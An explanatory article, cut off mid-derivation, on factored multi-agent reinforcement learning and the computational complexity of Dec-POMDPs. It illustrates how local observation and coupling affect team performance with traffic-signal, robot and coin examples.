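# Independent Agents with Shared Rewards: Factored Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and the Hardness of Dec-POMDPs

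## Decision processes, policies and complexity classes

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several agents can learn to act well together when the whole team receives one shared reward. In the factored version, each agent has its own state and actions. Researchers model such teams with extensions of the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. The most general extension in common use is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Researchers also draw on operations research, control theory and computational complexity theory, and common examples include road traffic, power networks and teams of robots.

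Two neighbouring road junctions each have a signal controller that decides which approach gets the green light. Each controller counts the cars at its own stop lines but doesn't have the other's counts. Half a minute after cars leave one junction, they reach the other, and the city scores both controllers by a single number, the total delay of all drivers. If the western controller gives a long green just as the eastern queue peaks, it will add to a jam that its own sensors do not register. A central computer with all the counts could avoid this. We can then ask how much worse the two controllers must do without a central computer, and how hard it is to compute the best pair of rules for them. Both questions need a model of choice over time, and the second also needs an exact definition of "hard". It is easiest to set these up for a single controller first.

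### A controller that sees the whole state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. For a single traffic junction, the state might be the queue lengths and the current light, the action "hold" or "switch", and the reward the negative of the number of waiting cars. The state must include any information that would help predict the next state or reward, such as a platoon of cars already approaching from upstream.

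A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the total reward that a run collects. With a finite horizon of $T$ steps it is a plain sum, and with no fixed end it is usual to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t), \qquad G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. The transitions and the policy are both stochastic, so the objective is the expected return.

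The value function is the expected return from a given state under a given policy, and the Q-function is the expected return when the controller takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G \mid s_0=s\big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

If some action has a higher Q-value in some state than the policy's average there, switching to it improves the policy. With a finite horizon, this gives an exact method that starts at the last step, where the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. The method records the value of each state, moves back one step, chooses the best action given those values, and repeats. Each backward step goes through every combination of state, action and next state once, so the method takes about $T\,|S|^2|A|$ operations. The result is a short table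 with one action per state and time step, because in an MDP the past gives no useful information beyond the current state.

This method requires the tables. Reinforcement learning is for the case where they are unknown or too large, and the controller has to improve from sampled experience. One family of methods writes the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, say) and climbs the gradient of the expected return $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient is

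$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;Q^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and the Q-value weights it by the expected return from that action. The transition table drops out of the derivative because it does not depend on $\theta$, so the controller can estimate the gradient by running the policy and averaging. Gradient ascent stops wherever the gradient is zero, which may not be at the best policy.

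### A controller that sees only part of the state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a controller with imperfect sensors. It adds to the MDP a set $\Omega$ of observations and a table of the probability of each observation after each transition. The controller receives the observation but not the state. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) treats the MDP as the special case in which every observation determines the state. It defines a policy for the general case as a mapping from sequences of observations to actions.

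The whole sequence matters because the latest observation no longer settles what the controller ought to believe. Suppose a queue is either long or short, with even odds at the start, and a detector reports its length correctly 80% of the time. One reading of "long" puts the probability of a long queue at 0.8. If the queue has not changed in the meantime, a second "long" raises it to $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, about 0.94. But a "short" followed by a "long" leaves it at 0.5. The latest reading is "long" in all three cases, and a controller that must decide whether to spend thirty seconds of green should not treat them alike. (Past actions need no separate record: a controller with a deterministic policy can work them out from the observations.)

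The arithmetic here is Bayes' rule, and it works for any POMDP. If $b(s)$ is the current probability of state $s$, then after action $a$ and observation $o$ the new probability is

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o\mid s,a,s').$$

This distribution, the belief state, contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and in principle the backward method applies to it. However, each history can lead to a different belief, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. With two possible observations, the controller must act at 1,023 histories for a horizon of 10 and at more than $10^{15}$ for a horizon of 50. A policy written as a table is therefore exponentially long in the horizon. With two actions, the horizon-10 problem has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies.

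### From best policies to yes-or-no questions

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input, and it mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. The search for the best policy is therefore usually turned into a yes-or-no question by adding a threshold $K$ to the input and asking whether some policy has an expected return of at least $K$. Anyone who can compute the best return can answer this with a single comparison, so if the threshold question is hard, so is the optimization. Conversely, about twenty threshold questions, each halving the remaining range, locate the best return to within a millionth of the original range.

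Let $n$ be the length of the input, here the number of symbols it takes to write down the tables, the horizon and the threshold. Five classes matter:

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning within $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$.
- NP contains the problems for which a machine may guess a solution and then check it in polynomial time. To decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, the machine guesses an assignment and evaluates the formula. The guess is lucky by definition: if a valid solution exists, the machine finds it.
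- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs.
- EXP allows an ordinary computer exponential time, up to $2^{n^k}$ steps.
- NEXP allows a guess followed by a check in exponential time, so the guess itself may be exponentially long.

A machine that guesses a solution and then checks it is a theoretical device for measuring how hard a problem is. One problem in NEXP is to decide whether a graph with $2^{100}$ vertices has a path that visits every vertex exactly once, where the graph is described by a small circuit that computes whether an edge joins any two vertices. The circuit fits on a page, but a path is a list of $2^{100}$ vertices. Similarly, a Dec-POMDP can have a short description while the history-dependent policies that must be guessed are enormous.

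The classes are nested as P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP. NP lies in PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can try all the guesses of an NP problem in turn, reusing the space. PSPACE lies in EXP because such a machine has only exponentially many configurations, so if it halts, it halts within exponential time. Nobody has proved that any two neighbouring classes in this chain differ, but some classes further apart are known to differ. The time hierarchy theorem, which states roughly that enough extra time always makes new problems solvable, separates P from EXP, and therefore also from NEXP, which contains EXP.

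Problem A reduces to problem B if a fast procedure turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any method for B then also solves A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. "Fast" means polynomial time for the larger classes, but reductions for P are conventionally limited to logarithmic memory because a polynomial-time reduction could solve the problem outright.

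The short-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance exactly. Unlike the corresponding claim for NP-complete problems, this does not depend on the assumption that P differs from NP. A polynomial-time algorithm would put all of NEXP inside P, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. Some methods may still do well on particular instances.

### Whether NEXP-complete problems need more than exponential time

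Bernstein and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that if EXP differs from NEXP, their decentralized problems take more than exponential time in the worst case. In the horizon-10 example, this condition determines whether the effort is on the scale of writing out one policy, with its 1,023 entries, or closer to that of trying all $2^{1023}$ policies. When they wrote, most theorists believed that the two classes differ, but nobody had proved it.

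The separation of EXP from NEXP is still unproved in December 2026, though the evidence for this is indirect. A padding argument shows that proving EXP ≠ NEXP would also prove P ≠ NP. Any NEXP problem can be padded by adding exponentially many blank symbols to each input. Measured against the longer input, the same guess-and-check takes only polynomial time, so the padded problem is in NP. If P equalled NP, an ordinary computer could solve the padded problem in polynomial time, and hence the original in exponential time, so EXP would equal NEXP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post of 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics, so the separation of EXP from NEXP must be unproved too. There was a major advance this year on the algebraic analogue of P versus NP, but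 in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) Fortnow judges that the proof offers no technique strong enough for the traditional classes.

This leaves the possibility that someone has proved the two classes *equal*, which would not settle P versus NP. The nearest thing is OpenAI's October refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables to a clause) needs time exponential in the number of variables. As Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result also gives a faster way to replace guessing in general. A guess-and-check computation of $T$ steps now takes an ordinary machine at most

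$$2^{O\left(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T}\right)}$$

steps, where plain search takes $2^{O(T)}$. For EXP to equal NEXP, the exponent would have to fall from nearly $T$ to a power of $\log T$, which is nowhere close. A September preprint, *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026), points the same way. It contains a proof that NEXP equals REXP, the randomized version of exponential time, on an unproved assumption about satisfiability. REXP lies between EXP and NEXP, so if those two were known to coincide the assumption would be unnecessary.

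### The baseline for a single controller

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding an optimal policy for an MDP, which has a single controller, is P-complete, whether the horizon is finite or the criterion is discounted or average cost over an infinite horizon. The backward method above shows that the finite-horizon problem is in P. Because the problem is also P-complete, highly parallel algorithms most likely cannot solve it much faster. This difficulty comes from chance, since fast parallel methods can solve the deterministic versions. With partial observation, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

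Bernstein and colleagues state these bounds for horizons shorter than the number of states. Without a limit, the number of steps could be exponential in the length of the input, since a horizon of a million takes only twenty binary digits to write. The restriction makes the hardness results stronger, because even short problems are hard, but the upper bounds depend on it.

A POMDP can be solved in polynomial memory, even though its policies are exponentially long, because the algorithm never has to write out a whole policy. The problem forms a tree in which the controller's actions alternate with random observations. A program can evaluate this tree one branch at a time, taking the best value over actions and the probability-weighted sum over observations. This takes exponential time, but the program stores only the branch it is on.

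The POMDP problem is PSPACE-hard because a small POMDP can encode a PSPACE-complete game. In the game, a player and a coin take turns setting the variables of a logical formula made of clauses that must all be true. Deciding whether the player can guarantee a true formula, however the coin falls, is PSPACE-complete. The POMDP starts by picking a clause at random and hiding it from the controller. The controller sets the player's variables, observes the coin's, and loses a point at the end if the hidden clause is false. Its expected score is zero only if it satisfies every clause for every sequence of coin results, so a policy can reach the threshold $K=0$ exactly when the player can guarantee a true formula. The state only needs to record the hidden clause, whether some variable has already made it true, the position in the list of variables and the coin's last result. If the controller could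 see the clause, the problem would be an ordinary MDP, solvable in polynomial time.

The tree walk works because one controller knows its history and can choose the best action for that history without considering other branches. Two controllers with separate observations cannot do this, and the same short-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for them.

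## States and actions split among agents

A single MDP can in principle describe a city with 20 signal controllers and one score for total delay, but its tables would be very long because each state has to record the queues at all 20 junctions. Most of the rows would also repeat one another, because within half a minute a green light in one district has no effect on a queue in another. A factored model, whose joint state and joint action have one component per agent, removes the repetition.

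### The factored model

Number the agents 1 to $n$. Agent $i$ has a set $S_i$ of local states and a set $A_i$ of actions, and the whole system has

$$S=S_1\times\cdots\times S_n,\qquad A=A_1\times\cdots\times A_n.$$

A joint state $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ lists every agent's local state, and a joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ lists every agent's action. Some models add a shared component $S_0$ for things that affect the agents but that they cannot change. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) gives weather and time as examples.

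Let $N(i)$ be the set of agents, including $i$ itself, whose states and actions affect agent $i$'s next state. The transition probability is then a product with one factor per agent:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i\big(s_i'\mid s_{N(i)},a_{N(i)}\big).$$

The dependency graph has an arrow from $j$ to $i$ whenever $j$ belongs to $N(i)$. An agent with fewer incoming arrows has a smaller table. The graph is usually drawn as a dynamic Bayesian network, with the current variables in one column, the next variables in a second, and arrows from the first column to the second.

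*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a ring of networked computers, where a failure can spread from each machine to the next. If a machine and its predecessor both work, the machine still works a step later with probability 0.95. If the predecessor has failed, this drops to 0.475. A failed machine recovers without a reboot with probability 0.0475, or 0.0238 if its predecessor has also failed, and a reboot always succeeds. The same five numbers apply to every machine, so a ring of 40 machines can be described with 40 copies of a five-number table, even though its joint state space has $2^{40}$ elements, about a trillion.

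The product form assumes that, given the current joint state and action, each agent's next state is drawn independently. This assumption fails when two robots push a crate from opposite sides, because their outcomes are linked: the crate cannot move both ways. Guestrin and colleagues handle such cases by also allowing arrows between variables of the same time step.

Rewards often split as well, into a sum of terms that each depend on a few agents:

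$$r(s,a)=\sum_j r_j\big(s_{M(j)},a_{M(j)}\big),$$

where $M(j)$ is the set of agents that matter to term $j$. The administrator of the computer network earns money for each working machine, and a city's total delay is the sum of the delays at its junctions.

### Twenty agents

Twenty agents with 10 local states and 2 actions each have $10^{20}$ joint states and $2^{20}$, about a million, joint actions. A policy for a central controller needs an entry for each joint state, and a computer reading a billion entries a second would take about 3,200 years to read them all. The full transition table has about $10^{46}$ entries. A twenty-first agent would multiply the number of joint states by ten and double the number of joint actions.

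If the agents are uncoupled, each needs a Q-table of only $10\times 2=20$ entries, so a team of 20 needs 400, and each new agent adds 20 more. Coupling makes the description longer, but it stays small. Suppose the agents sit on a ring, and each agent's next state depends on its own state and action and those of its two neighbours. Each factor $P_i$ then covers $10^3$ combinations of states and $2^3$ of actions, with ten possible next states for each, or 80,000 entries. The whole system takes 1.6 million entries, which fit in a laptop's memory.

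### Why coupling prevents separate solutions

An agent's own 20-entry problem may not be fully specified until the other agents' policies are fixed, so the agents can't simply solve their problems separately. Consider two neighboring junctions, where the eastern controller needs the probability that its queue will grow during a red light. Suppose this is 0.9 when the western junction has just released a platoon of vehicles and 0.1 when it hasn't. If the western controller releases platoons half the time, the overall probability is 0.5. If it changes its policy and releases them nine times in ten, the probability rises to 0.82. Where traffic flows both ways, the western controller's problem also depends on the eastern controller's policy.

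The junctions also affect each other's rewards, so knowing the right probabilities would not be enough. If a long green light in the west saves 5 minutes of delay there but adds 8 minutes in the east, a western controller that minimizes its own queue chooses it, and total delay rises by 3 minutes.

Local transitions and local rewards usually don't lead to a value function made of local terms. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013) points out that the value function generally depends on every variable that influences a reward, directly or indirectly. On the ring of 20 agents, an agent's reward one step from now depends on its immediate neighbours' present states. Its reward two steps from now also depends on their neighbours' states, and by the tenth step it depends on the states of all 20 agents. The exact value function therefore needs an entry for each of the $10^{20}$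 joint states, although the system's description fits on a laptop.

The graph determines how far the dependence reaches. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace its arrows backwards through time to find exactly which agents' states and actions determine a given agent's long-run reward. On a one-way street of 20 junctions with traffic flowing east, where each controller sees only its own queue, the westernmost junction's future delay depends on that junction alone. The easternmost junction's delay depends on all 20, which means $20^{20}$ combinations of states and actions. Even the western controller cannot safely work alone, because its choices change every delay downstream and those delays count towards the team's reward.

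Guestrin and colleagues instead approximate the value function as a sum of terms that each involve a few variables, which lets them handle problems with more than $10^{40}$ states. The result can depend on how the fit weights the states. In a four-state example from Koller and Parr, giving more weight to the states that the current policy visits most often makes policy improvement alternate forever between "always left" and "always right", neither of which is optimal. Weighting all states equally leads to the best policy in two rounds. In some networks, agents also affect each other less with distance, so a table covering only an agent's neighbourhood is nearly enough.

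### Transition, observation and reward independence

In some teams the agents interact in only one respect, such as through the reward, and which one it is matters a good deal. Becker and colleagues define three kinds of independence, which Allen and Zilberstein restate with small changes in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*. Below, $\hat s_i=(s_i,s_0)$ is agent $i$'s local state together with the shared component, and $-i$ denotes everything that does not belong to agent $i$.

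The standard illustration comes from *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011). Two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other, and a move sometimes fails and leaves the robot where it was.

A model is **transition independent** if there are functions $P_0,\dots,P_n$ such that

$$\Pr(s_i'\mid s,a,s_{-i}')=\begin{cases}P_0(s_0'\mid s_0) & i=0\\ P_i(s_i'\mid \hat s_i,a_i,s_0') & i\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

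An agent's next local state may depend only on its own state, its own action and the shared component. The meeting robots satisfy this because whether one robot's move succeeds is independent of the other robot. Goldman and Zilberstein then add obstacles that the robots can push. The property fails if both push the same obstacle from opposite sides, because where each robot ends up then depends on what the other does. The formula also conditions on the others' *next* states, which rules out shared randomness. If a gust of wind stops both robots, one robot's failure is evidence about the other's, so the model is transition independent only if the gust is part of $S_0$.

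**Observation independence** is the corresponding condition on what the agents perceive. In the version of Becker and colleagues, there are functions $O_1,\dots,O_n$ such that

$$\Pr(o_i\mid s,a,s',o_{-i})=O_i(o_i\mid \hat s_i,a_i,\hat s_i').$$

Allen and Zilberstein leave out the earlier state $\hat s_i$. A robot that observes only its own position satisfies both versions of the property. If the robots carry flashlights, the property fails, because what one robot can see depends on whether the other has its light on. A mark left on a rock would also violate the property, so Becker and colleagues allow a Mars rover to leave one only if no other rover can detect it.

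Local full observability means that each agent's observation determines its own $\hat s_i$. It neither implies observation independence nor follows from it. If a robot knows its exact position and also notices the other robot's flashlight, local full observability holds but observation independence does not. A robot with a noisy position sensor that no other agent affects satisfies observation independence, but its observation does not determine its $\hat s_i$.

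A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which all the agents' observations taken together reveal the joint state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if a Dec-MDP has independent transitions and observations, each agent knows its own local state exactly. Suppose one reading of the first robot's sensor fitted two different positions. The second robot's reading carries no information about the first robot, so the two readings together would not reveal the joint state. Their model has no shared component, and the result can fail with one. If the weather is shared and only the second robot has a barometer, the robots' observations together can reveal the joint state, but the first robot doesn't know the weather. Becker and colleagues, who do include $S_0$, assume local full observability separately.

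A model is **reward independent** if there are local rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$ and a function $f$ such that

$$R(s,a)=f\big(R_1(\hat s_1,a_1),\dots,R_n(\hat s_n,a_n)\big),$$

and if replacing one agent's action by another raises or lowers $f$ exactly when it raises or lowers that agent's own $R_i$. The usual choice of $f$ is the sum. Rovers that explore separate areas, with a payment for each site, fit this definition.

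When rovers' areas overlap, the team reward does not split into a local score for each rover. Suppose the first sample of a rock is worth 10, a second sample of the same rock adds 1, and each drilling costs 2 in battery. The team earns 8 if one rover drills and 7 if both do. A rover should therefore drill only if its partner does not, and no local score can rank drilling correctly in both cases. An action can also be worth more when the partner acts too. For example, two photographs may be enough to make a 3D model, while one alone is nearly worthless. The meeting robots are fully coupled, since a cell is a good place to stand only if the other robot is there.

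Becker and colleagues state that a model with all three properties and local full observability decomposes into $n$ separate MDPs. This is true when $f$ is a sum, but false for some other functions their definition allows, because the condition on $f$ compares actions one step at a time. Suppose two machines each have a single charge that raises the machine's local reward from 1 to 2 for one step, and the team earns the product of the two local rewards at each step. The condition holds because a higher local reward always raises the product. Over two steps, each machine collects a total local reward of 3 whichever step it uses its charge in, so both choices are optimal in its local problem. But the team earns $4+1=5$ if both machines use their charges in the same step and $2+2=4$ if they don't.

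When the reward is a sum, solving the problem takes far less computation. For the 20 agents above and a horizon of 50, the backward method takes about 10,000 operations per agent, or 200,000 for the team. If one of the properties fails, this shortcut no longer works, and the difficulty of the problem depends on which property failed.

### Compact descriptions and separate observations

The word "factored" describes how a model is written, not what each agent observes. The administrator in the computer example sees all the machines, so that problem is an ordinary MDP with a short description. Conversely, two agents can have separate sensors in a system small enough to write out as a full table.

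Syed and Bai describe each system with three separate graphs, one for transitions, one for observations and one for rewards. In their example of heating control, heat passes through walls, so the transition graph joins rooms that share a wall. If each controller measures only its own room and is rewarded only for that room, the other two graphs have no edges. A central display of all the temperatures would change the observation graph but not the transition graph. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, use the name "independent multi-agents" for teams in which each agent sees only its own state and acts independently, while transitions and rewards may depend on the other agents. Such teams are observation independent but need not be transition or reward independent. Their examples are traffic control and power systems.

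A short description can make planning hard even for one controller that sees everything. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that MDP planning is in P when the input lists every state. A factored model with $m$ yes-or-no variables may need only a few numbers per variable, but it has $2^m$ states. The backward method still works, but it takes time exponential in the length of the input.

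*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proves that deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with sufficient probability is EXP-complete for compactly described problems. Since P and EXP differ, no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the branch-by-branch search that solves the POMDP in polynomial memory works here too. Without that limit, a branch can be too long to store, because 40 yes-or-no variables are enough to count to a trillion.

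The result does not depend on a particular notation, since Littman also shows that several common ones convert into each other with at most polynomial growth in size. It also does not depend much on the goal-reaching objective. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk note in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that discounted reward is essentially equivalent, though a compact problem may need a discount factor exponentially close to 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about $10^{-46}$ of its value, so very long plans stop mattering.

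*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies the complexity of finite-horizon problems for many combinations of policy type and representation, some of which are provably intractable. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* summarizes this line of work as showing a general exponential increase in complexity, for example from polynomial to exponential time.

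Part of the difficulty is that the answer can be too long to write down. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* shows that some compactly described MDPs have optimal policies with no polynomial-size description, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a tower of complexity classes built on NP) collapses, which most theorists doubt. Without relying on such an assumption, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, construct a broad class of MDPs in which small circuits compute the transitions and rewards, but the optimal Q-function requires exponentially large ones. Their result covers only circuits with a fixed number of layers.

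A complexity result for a team therefore means little until one knows how its authors measured the input:

| Problem | Who sees what | Input | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One controller sees the joint state | Every state listed | P-complete |
| Factored MDP, polynomially many steps | One controller sees the joint state | Compact description | PSPACE-complete |
| Factored MDP, no limit on steps | One controller sees the joint state | Compact description | EXP-complete |
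| Dec-POMDP, horizon below the number of states | Each agent has its own observations | Every joint state listed | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | Each agent sees its local state | Every joint state listed | NP-complete |

The agents' separate observations make the Dec-POMDP NEXP-complete, even when the model is not compressed. Bernstein and colleagues write out the full probability tables, and their hard instances have only two agents and a state set small enough to list.

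The NP result depends on the policies being short. Goldman and Zilberstein show that under these assumptions each agent needs only one action for each local state and time step. With the 20 agents and a horizon of 50, that is 500 entries per agent and 10,000 for the team, so a guessed joint policy is easy to write down. Checking it by summing over all joint states would still take $10^{20}$ terms per step, which counts as polynomial only because the input already lists those states. Checking is faster if there is no shared component and the reward is a sum of terms that each involve a few agents. The agents' local states are then statistically independent, so a program can compute each agent's state probabilities separately and combine only the few that each term needs.

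## What an agent loses by seeing only its own state

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is an MDP with several agents, one shared reward and an explicit account of what each agent observes. For $n$ agents it is a tuple

$$\big\langle S,\{A_i\},P,R,\{\Omega_i\},O,T\big\rangle .$$

The joint states $S$, actions $A_i$, transition probabilities $P$ and team reward $R$ are as before. The new parts are $\Omega_i$, the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid s,a,s')$, the probability of each combination of observations after a transition. $T$ is the horizon. The process starts in a known state, but adding a first step that draws the state at random allows a random start. With a single agent the model is a POMDP, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out.

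Each agent follows a local policy, which uses only its own observations. A history-based local policy maps sequences of observations to actions, $\pi_i:\Omega_i^*\to A_i$, and a memoryless one uses only the latest observation. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent. If the agents randomize, each draws its action independently, which makes the joint policy a product policy.

These limits apply only while the agents are acting. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that before the run the agents can share everything they know and choose their policies together, so they can agree on conventions, such as meeting at one place if the sun shines and at another if it rains.

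### Joint and local observability

A Dec-POMDP is fully observable if every agent can work out the new joint state $s'$ from its own observation. It is jointly observable, and therefore a Dec-MDP, if some function $J$ recovers the joint state from all the observations together, with

$$J(o_1,\dots,o_n)=s'$$

for every combination that can occur. Local full observability is a condition on each agent separately: for every $i$, some function $L_i$ satisfies $L_i(o_i)=s_i'$.

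A model can satisfy either of these last two conditions without the other. Two robots that know their own positions exactly are locally observable, but if the state also includes terrain that neither can sense, their observations together do not reveal the joint state. Conversely, suppose a robot stands to the left or right of a wall and its sensor returns a random bit. A second robot's sensor returns the same bit if the first robot is on the left and the opposite bit if it is on the right. The two readings together reveal which side the first robot is on, but either one alone gives no information about its position.

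In this model, agent $i$ observes exactly its own local state, $o_i=s_i$, and the joint state is the list of these local states. The agents' observations together determine the joint state, so the model is a Dec-MDP. Allen and Zilberstein caution that this joint observability does not give any individual agent the joint state. With 20 agents and 10 local states each, an agent that knows its own state still can't tell apart $10^{19}$ joint states.

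In a multi-agent MDP, every agent sees the whole joint state, so acting separately does not reduce the reward the team can achieve. The agents can compute an optimal joint policy beforehand and then each carry out their own part. They only need to agree in advance on how to break ties. For example, two robots in a corridor can pass each other by both keeping left or both keeping right, but they must choose the same convention.

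A central controller can imitate any set of local policies, and a history-based policy can ignore its history, so the best achievable returns satisfy

$$V_{\text{memoryless}}\;\le\; V_{\text{history}}\;\le\; V_{\text{central}}.$$

The team loses $V_{\text{central}} - V_{\text{history}}$ because its agents observe different things, and a further $V_{\text{history}} - V_{\text{memoryless}}$ because they forget.

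### Three senses of "independent"

Researchers use "independent" to mean three different things about agents. DeWeese and Qu mean that each agent's policy depends only on its own state. In independent learning, each agent runs its own training algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. Transition independence is a property of the environment in which no agent's state or action affects another agent's next state. The examples below combine these properties in different ways.

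| System | Policy uses only the agent's own state | Each agent trains alone | Transitions are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring signal controllers, each learning from its own queue | yes | yes | no |
| The same two learners, each supplied with both queues | no | yes | no |
| Two meeting robots that can see each other, with one program planning for both | no | no | yes |
| The number-matching agents of DeWeese and Qu | yes | no | yes |

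In the number-matching problem, two agents each hold a 0 or a 1, and an agent's action is the number it will hold next. The team gains 3 when both choose 0 and 10 when both choose 1, and loses 5 for each agent that switches. Neither agent can affect the other's number, and each sees only its own, but they are trained jointly. Each agent has four deterministic policies (always 0, always 1, keep, flip), which makes 16 pairs, and the algorithm adjusts one weight for each pair. These weights can correlate the agents' choices in ways that no product policy can reproduce. DeWeese and Qu therefore draw a single pair at the end, and each agent can carry out its own policy from that pair separately.

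### A coin that one agent must remember

The drawback of local observation is easiest to see in a problem with one bit of information. Agent 1's local state holds the result of one fair coin flip throughout. Agent 2's state is blank at step 0, shows the result at step 1 and is blank again at step 2, when agent 2 must name the result. The team earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Both agents know the current step.

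A central controller looks at agent 1's state at step 2 and earns 1. A history-based local policy also earns 1, because agent 2 has seen either "blank, heads, blank" or "blank, tails, blank" and can answer accordingly. A memoryless policy has only the final blank to go on. If it names heads with probability $p$, it is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12 ,$$

whatever $p$ is. The clock doesn't help, since agent 2 sees a blank at step 2 in both cases.

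The two agents together form an ordinary MDP, so the past gives no useful information beyond the current joint state. Agent 2's local state lacks this property, because two runs can put agent 2 in the same local state and still require different answers. Memory makes up for the part of the joint state that agent 2 can't see. Here one remembered bit is enough, and if a designer added that bit to agent 2's local state, a memoryless policy could earn 1. Encoding every possible history this way would make the set of local states exponentially large.

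If the link between the agents is cut, agent 2's state stays blank at every step, so its history is the same for heads and tails. Every local policy then earns 1/2, with or without memory, while the central controller still earns 1. Random numbers that the agents shared before the run would not help, because the numbers are unrelated to the coin.

### Paying to inform

Suppose agent 1 decides whether agent 2's state will show the coin at step 1, and showing it reduces the team's reward by 0.2. If agent 1 must decide before the coin lands, the best team value is 0.8, since showing the coin yields $1-0.2$ and not showing it yields 0.5. Showing the coin changes neither the coin nor the reward for naming it, so the only benefit is the information agent 2 gains.

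If agent 1 decides after it has seen the coin, the team can do better still. Agent 1 shows heads and hides tails, and agent 2 takes a blank at step 1 to mean tails, so a blank is as informative as seeing the coin. Agent 2 is then always right, and the team incurs the penalty for showing only half the time, for a value of 0.9. This works only because the agents agreed beforehand on what a blank would mean. Without the agreement, they can be stuck at "never show" and "always answer heads", which earns 0.5. Neither agent can improve on this by changing its own policy alone, so agents that learn separately can get trapped at such pairs of policies.

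Agents can communicate without sending messages, which Goldman and Zilberstein call indirect communication. In their account, an action can gather information, change the environment, and affect what another agent observes. In one of their examples, two robots agree to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and at another place otherwise. Robot 1 can then work out where to go from robot 2's position. Similarly, in traffic control, an eastern controller that sees its queue suddenly grow can infer that the western controller has just given a green light.

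### When the current state and the time are enough

In the coin problem, memory was worth 1/2 when agent 1's state could affect agent 2's, and nothing when it couldn't. The second case is an instance of Goldman and Zilberstein's result that when transitions and observations are independent, each agent needs only one action for each local state and time step. We can see why this holds for two agents in two steps.

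Let $h_i$ be everything that agent $i$ has seen and done up to time $t$. Under any pair of local policies, the probability of a pair of histories is a product of factors, one for each choice and one for each move. Each choice depends only on that agent's own history, and each move only on its own state and action. Grouping the factors by agent gives

$$\Pr(h_1,h_2)=\Pr(h_1)\,\Pr(h_2).$$

Agent 1's history therefore gives it no information about agent 2. Agent 1 can use agent 2's policy to forecast agent 2's state and action at time $t$ before the run, and nothing in agent 1's history changes that forecast.

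Now hold agent 2's policy fixed and average the reward over the forecast:

$$\bar r_t(s_1,a_1)=\sum_{s_2,\,a_2}\Pr\nolimits_t(s_2,a_2)\;R\big((s_1,s_2),(a_1,a_2)\big).$$

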